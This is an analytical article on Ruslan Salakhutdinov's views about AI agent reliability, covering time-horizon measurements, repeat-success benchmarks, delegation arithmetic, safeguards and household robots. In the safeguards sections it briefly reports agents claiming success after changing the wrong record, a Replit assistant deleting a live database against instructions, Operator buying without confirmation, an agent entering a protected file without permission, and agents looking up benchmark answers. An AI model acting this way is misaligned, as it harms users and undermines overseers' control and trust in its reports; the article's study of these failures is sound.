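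Other researchers attribute the problem to how agents plan and remember. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured a task's length by the minimum number of actions needed to complete it, then lengthened tasks by adding necessary steps or joining several tasks together. In more than 3,100 runs with versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4, planning errors and forgotten information became the main causes of failure as tasks grew longer. *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) instead attributes the problem to how agents observe pages, citing evidence that they get stuck in loops and lose track of the goal before they run out of memory.

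These explanations can be compatible with Salakhutdinov's, since poor training could be why models plan badly. The LongHorizon-Harness result is harder to fit into his account, because if the same model can complete far more tasks with better records, a weak training signal isn't the only obstacle.

### Comparing long software tasks

The longest series of measurements comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It measures the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert takes. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR runs a model several times on each task and fits a logistic curve to its successes, which can be written as

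p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and k determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When t = h, the chance is 50%. The value h is the model's time horizon.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 on software tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the lower end is longer than the two to three hours at which Salakhutdinov put success at 45 to 50%. This supports his view that agents are better at software than at web work, but the gap is smaller than it looks because Opus completed 76.5% of the Odysseys tasks when it had enough steps.

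The exact horizons are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although their doubling rate hardly changed. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI models. Increasing a model's horizon from three to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

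METR's latest tests address Salakhutdinov's diagnosis more directly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is an update that includes more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models continued to improve exponentially on some tasks but remained weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Salakhutdinov's account predicts this pattern, though the evidence comes from research tasks, not websites.

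### Coding agents since January 2025

Salakhutdinov told Jacobsen in January 2025 that AI was helping programmers write better code but "hasn't replaced professional coders". He gave reliability as the reason, saying he wouldn't delegate a task to a system that was right only 80% of the time. By May 2026, he was citing coding as an example of a field where verifiable rewards had made training work.

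Progress in between was faster than specialists expected. In January 2026, when the leading model had a software time horizon of about five hours, Cotra predicted that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, after the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, she called her forecast much too conservative.

Researchers in this field now use coding agents in their own work. ErnestScribbler says AI wrote practically all the code for the reanalysis of METR's data. Salakhutdinov's group used Claude Code to make several plots for the Odysseys paper and to look for problems in the paper. The group reviewed the examples Claude Code picked out. Newsroom America describes a heavily redacted METR study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

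People still have good reason to check the results. On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, agents stopped 14 runs on their own before finishing the task, though they had earned at least 75% of the credit. Seven models stopped early on the same task, each with about 20 minutes left.

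## Reliability, irreversible actions and household robots

Salakhutdinov's most persistent objection to agents is that they make too many mistakes to work alone. He told Jacobsen in January 2025 that he didn't want an assistant that got one flight booking in five wrong, calling it "just not acceptable". He used the same example sixteen months later in DataFramed's *How AI Agents Will Work While You Sleep* (2026), where he said he wanted reliability near 99.99%, or one failure in 10,000.

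The 80% is his illustration, not a measurement, but tests of similar work give scores around that level or lower. For *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), a different team from PANDO's, wrote 507 business tasks, such as changing a reservation or refunding part of an order. The agent talks to a simulated customer and updates the company's records, and it fails if it leaves any record wrong or changes one it shouldn't have touched. On the 104 travel and hotel tasks, the best model, GPT-5.4, succeeded in 68.1% of its attempts and Claude Opus 5 in 50.0%. On the retail tasks, Kimi K3 scored highest, at 82.2%.

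### When delegating pays

Whether 80% is good enough depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose that a successful attempt is worth B to the user, a failed one costs L, and the agent succeeds with probability p. Delegating pays on average when pB is greater than (1 − p)L, which is the same as

p / (1 − p) > L / B

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time is worth using if the harm from a failure is less than four times the benefit of a success. At a 99.99% success rate, the harm can be up to 9,999 times the benefit.

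If a correct flight booking saves the user $20 worth of time and a wrong ticket wastes $300, the agent has to be right about 94% of the time to break even. An agent that is right 80% of the time would lose the user $44 per booking on average. A success rate of 99.99% would be necessary only if a wrong ticket cost almost $200,000. Salakhutdinov's standard is much stricter than his own example requires, and it would suit an agent that can delete a company's database better than one that books holidays.

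The same calculation explains why he is happy for agents to look for coupons. A failed search does the user almost no harm, so even an agent that usually fails can be worth running.

A human check that costs c and catches every error is worth making when c is less than (1 − p)L. For the 80% flight agent, that limit is $60. If the user spends $2 worth of time reviewing each booking before the agent pays, the agent goes from losing $44 to gaining $14. At 99.99%, the limit is three cents, and the user might as well stop checking. So 80% can be enough for an assistant whose work is reviewed, but something like 99.99% makes more sense as the standard for removing the reviewer.

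These averages weight all failures equally, though some do more harm than others. For this reason, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) leave safety out of their overall reliability score in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time could still do catastrophic harm in the other 1%, and an average would not show this.

### How often agents repeat a success

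An 80% success rate can describe two very different agents. One might always book simple trips correctly and always fail on complicated ones, so that its user soon learns which trips to hand over. Another might fail at random on one booking in five. Researchers tell these apart by running each task several times and calculating pass^k, the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed. If an agent succeeded in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

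C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With four successes in five attempts, the estimate for three in a row is 4/10, or 40%. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

Several groups published such figures in 2026. *CRM-Agent-Bench* tests work on customer records, and *FinancialAuditBench* tests auditing. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, by Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, uses the desktop tasks of OSWorld. The last column of the table shows what would happen if every task were equally hard and every run independent.

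| Test | Agent | Average per run | Runs per task | Succeeded every time | If all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CRM-Agent-Bench* | Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 3 | 73.5% | 58% |
| OSWorld (Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 3 | 61.2% | 35% |
| *FinancialAuditBench* | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 8 | 44% | 5% |
| *FinancialAuditBench* | GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 8 | 13% | 0.1% |
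| Business tasks (Li and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 20 | 47.5% | under 0.1% |
| Business tasks (Li and colleagues) | Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 20 | 17.6% | under 0.1% |

All the agents did much better than the figures in the last column, so their failures were far from random. Opus 5 completed nearly half of the business tasks in all twenty attempts. But each agent also had tasks that it completed in some attempts and not others, and these made up most of the tasks Kimi K3 could do at all.

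The most consistent result comes from Salakhutdinov's group. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 OSWorld tasks that they had selected to represent the full set. Its average score, counting partial credit, was 90.8%, with a spread of 1.8 points. It fully completed 42 tasks in all five runs and two in four runs, but never fully completed the other six. For someone using this agent on similar work, nearly all the risk lies in a small group of tasks that it consistently gets wrong.

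This weakens Salakhutdinov's complaint, but it doesn't show that any agent meets his standard. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, a tester would need about 30,000 attempts without a failure. Li and colleagues ran each model 10,140 times, which is unusually thorough but still not enough. The standard is also far above human performance on these tests, since people completed 72.4% of the OSWorld tasks.

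### Why the last few percent are hard

In the 2026 interview, Salakhutdinov contrasted AI training with aviation. After an air crash, investigators look for the cause, and a repair can remove that fault from every aircraft of the same type. Training a model on its mistake makes the mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out. An agent that has learned not to confuse two dates on one airline's site might still confuse them on another site or when the traveller words the request differently.

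Rabanser and colleagues tested for this by rewording requests, much as one customer might write "cancel my subscription" and another "end my plan". They ran 15 models on general research tasks and customer-service tasks. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which carries their latest results, shows that the highest-ranked agent lost no accuracy when its tools sometimes failed, but kept only 84% of its accuracy when the wording changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 61.2% of OSWorld tasks three times in a row, but only 55.7% when Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made cosmetic changes to the screen.

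Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried, with mixed results, to make three small models more reliable by removing their randomness, so that each always chose its most likely next word. OpenCUA's rate of three successes in a row rose from 12.5% to 18.0%, but a Qwen model's fell from 22.2% to 16.6%. A model without randomness will also repeat its mistakes exactly.

Salakhutdinov's other explanation is that models are often confidently wrong. He told Jacobsen about models that could solve Olympiad mathematics problems but got confused about whether 9 or 9.11 was larger. If an agent could detect when it was likely to be wrong, it could stop and ask, and the 20% of failures would matter much less.

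Rabanser and colleagues measured two parts of this ability by asking agents to rate their confidence after each task. Calibration is whether the ratings are right on average. For example, a calibrated agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks it rates at 80% confidence. Discrimination is whether the agent's successes get higher ratings than its failures. An agent that gave every booking 80% and got 80% of them right would have perfect calibration, but its ratings wouldn't help anyone find the bookings it got wrong.

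Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the research tasks. The tracker scores discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The most accurate agent on the list completes 80.0% of its tasks, which happens to match Salakhutdinov's example, and scores 0.54 on discrimination. The best discrimination score on the list is 0.75.

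### Catching mistakes before they do damage

Salakhutdinov doesn't expect training alone to close the gap, and suggests that an agent should ask the user when it is unsure. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that better information helps a great deal. When they rewrote the OSWorld instructions to spell out what counted as success, GPT-5's rate of three successes in a row rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. Allowing up to five retries, and telling the model only that its last attempt had failed, gave 55.7%. Retries with an explanation from a simulated user gave 63.2%. Sonnet 4.6 improved from 61.2% to 70.6% with the same explanations. Clearer instructions weren't always better than retries, though. Kimi K2.5 reached 38.2% with clearer instructions and 49.6% with retries.

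The simulated user had an advantage over a real one, because it drew on the benchmark's checks and spoke up after every failure. A real traveller may not discover the mistake until the agent has bought the ticket. To prevent that, the agent has to know when to ask, and a discrimination score of 0.54 suggests it would often ask about the wrong bookings.

He also suggests **comparing several runs**. Five agents could each search for a flight, and the program would buy the ticket that most of them chose. If each were right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 94% of the time. But agents running on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. A majority vote could fix only two of the eight tasks that Astra didn't complete every time. It would help more on the audit tasks, where Opus 5.5 succeeded every time on 44% and at least once on 87%. The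 agents also have to stop before doing anything irreversible, such as each buying a ticket.

**A second model can check the work** of the first. To raise an 80% agent to 99.99%, the checker would have to catch 1,999 of every 2,000 errors. The judges that researchers use to score web agents fall far short of that; the one in InSTA was right 82.6% of the time. A checker would also have to look at the records themselves, because the agent's report might seem correct even when the work is wrong. Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts ended normally after valid commands, and that agents sometimes reported success after changing the wrong record. Such changes were the main problem in 2.0% of Opus 5's failures, or about one in 150 of all its attempts. The true rate may be higher, since the researchers put each failure in only one category.

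**Fixed blocks on destructive actions** don't depend on a model's judgement. Ordinary software can stop an agent from deleting a database or spending more than $500. These blocks are the closest equivalent to an aircraft repair, and probably the most valuable of his remedies for the worst actions. Instructions to the model are a much weaker safeguard. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database although its instructions forbade it.

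Blocking every route is difficult. In the 2026 interview, Salakhutdinov described an agent that got into a protected file without permission. Princeton's researchers found a milder version of the problem, in which agents looked up benchmark answers on websites that published them. They blocked the common sites, but such a list covers only the sites someone has thought of. Blocks also can't stop an agent from carrying out a permitted action badly. The most common violation in the customer-service tests was a wrong charge or refund, and a rule that allows refunds will allow wrong ones unless it also checks the amount.

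The remaining option is human approval, which Rabanser and colleagues credit with the success of coding assistants. Programmers adopted these tools widely despite their mistakes because someone reviews the code before it takes effect. But the software has to enforce the approval step. Rabanser and colleagues cite a purchase that OpenAI's Operator agent made without the confirmation it was supposed to get. Checking also takes effort. They mention an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which the most common worry about AI was unreliability, including the burden of verifying its work. Someone who has to approve thirty steps may stop reading them, and an agent that works overnight can't wait for approval of each step.

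A sensible design would require the user's attention only for the few steps that can't be undone. When booking a flight, the agent could search freely, compare the results of its runs, and then show the user one page with the dates, names and price before it pays.

### The comparison with self-driving cars

Salakhutdinov expects agents to follow the path of self-driving cars, which got to about 80% quickly but made slow progress after 90%. He had similarly told Jacobsen in 2025 that the last 10 or 15% would be hard.

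The arithmetic supports him, since going from 80% to 90% means removing half of the failures, while going from 90% to 99.99% means removing 999 out of every 1,000 that remain. These failures are also harder to find, because an agent that is right 99.9% of the time fails only about once in 1,000 runs.

Rabanser and colleagues' main finding also seems to support him, because they report that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose rapidly. In the update, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on the research tasks. But the measure of consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is an agent's success rate on a task, so an agent that always fails gets a perfect score. The least accurate agent on the tracker completes 16.7% of its tasks and scores 0.80 for consistency, while one that completes 71.1% scores 0.71. A user would hardly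 call the first agent more reliable. The flat trend therefore understates how much more useful the newer agents have become.

Progress will probably be faster with software than with cars. An agent can retry a failed search, whereas a car can't undo a collision. The agent can also stop for an hour before paying, which a car can't do in traffic. Developers can train agents in practice software and send a correction to all users at once. Li and colleagues trained a Qwen model in their simulated companies and raised its success rate from 51.7% to 60.8%, above GPT-6 Astra's 58.3%. On the same tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 32.1% and the later Opus 5 scored 66.5%.

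These gains are impressive, but they all occurred below 80%, where Salakhutdinov already expects quick progress. The leading agents have passed 90% on OSWorld, and the best configurations Aggarwal and colleagues tested there reached 91.6%. Their tests don't cover enough time to show whether progress has slowed.

The comparison with cars works best for agents that act without supervision and can't undo their actions. It works less well for most office tasks, where a program can restore the previous version of a file or a person can quickly check the result. Many agents could be useful years before any is reliable enough to run a company's payments alone.

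### Robots in the home

Household robots lack most of the advantages that software agents have over cars. Salakhutdinov said in 2026 that a robot able to handle any object in any home was still far off.

The earlier agents in Salakhutdinov's Fields Institute talk had to find objects. A household robot also has to pick them up. To lift a mug, it needs to judge how heavy and slippery the mug is, where to hold it and how hard to grip, and the next object may be a wet wine glass or a plastic bag. Text and pictures from the internet contain little of this information. The robot also can't try five grips on a glass and keep the best result if the first one breaks it.

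Small errors add up in household tasks as they do on the web. If a robot handles each item correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 67% chance of unloading 40 items from a dishwasher without a mistake. At 99.9% per item, the chance is 96%.

By the delegation rule, though, a robot doesn't have to be nearly perfect at every chore. Some people would accept an occasional broken plate if they never had to unload the dishwasher again. The strict standard applies to accidents that hurt someone, such as a robot arm hitting a child. A robot that works slowly, uses little force and handles only sturdy objects could therefore be useful well before one that can handle anything.

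Salakhutdinov has reason to be cautious about his own forecast. When Jacobsen brought up the dishwasher in 2025, Salakhutdinov replied that ten years earlier people would have expected creative machines to be much harder to build than a robot that could unload a dishwasher. The opposite happened. He also said it was hard to predict anything more than five years ahead.

### His view of wider risks

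Salakhutdinov told Jacobsen that he accepted there was a "non-zero chance" of models becoming very dangerous. But he doesn't expect "the whole Skynet future", named after the computer system in the *Terminator* films, in which machines decide they no longer need people and take full control.

Salakhutdinov had asked Hinton, his former supervisor, why he was so worried, and understood him to want to make sure some resources went to safety research. Salakhutdinov agrees, and said that safety had never been the priority while most researchers concentrated on making models more capable. He wants more work on making models robust and on their economic effects. He mentioned a company that had laid off translators because machines did the work better and more cheaply, and asked how governments would retrain people if such changes came within five or ten years.

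Puri's podcast summary, *How AI Is Reshaping Industries and Society with Professor Ruslan Salakhutdinov*, also lists misinformation and deepfakes among Salakhutdinov's concerns. It describes him as wanting regulation to keep large corporations from monopolising AI.
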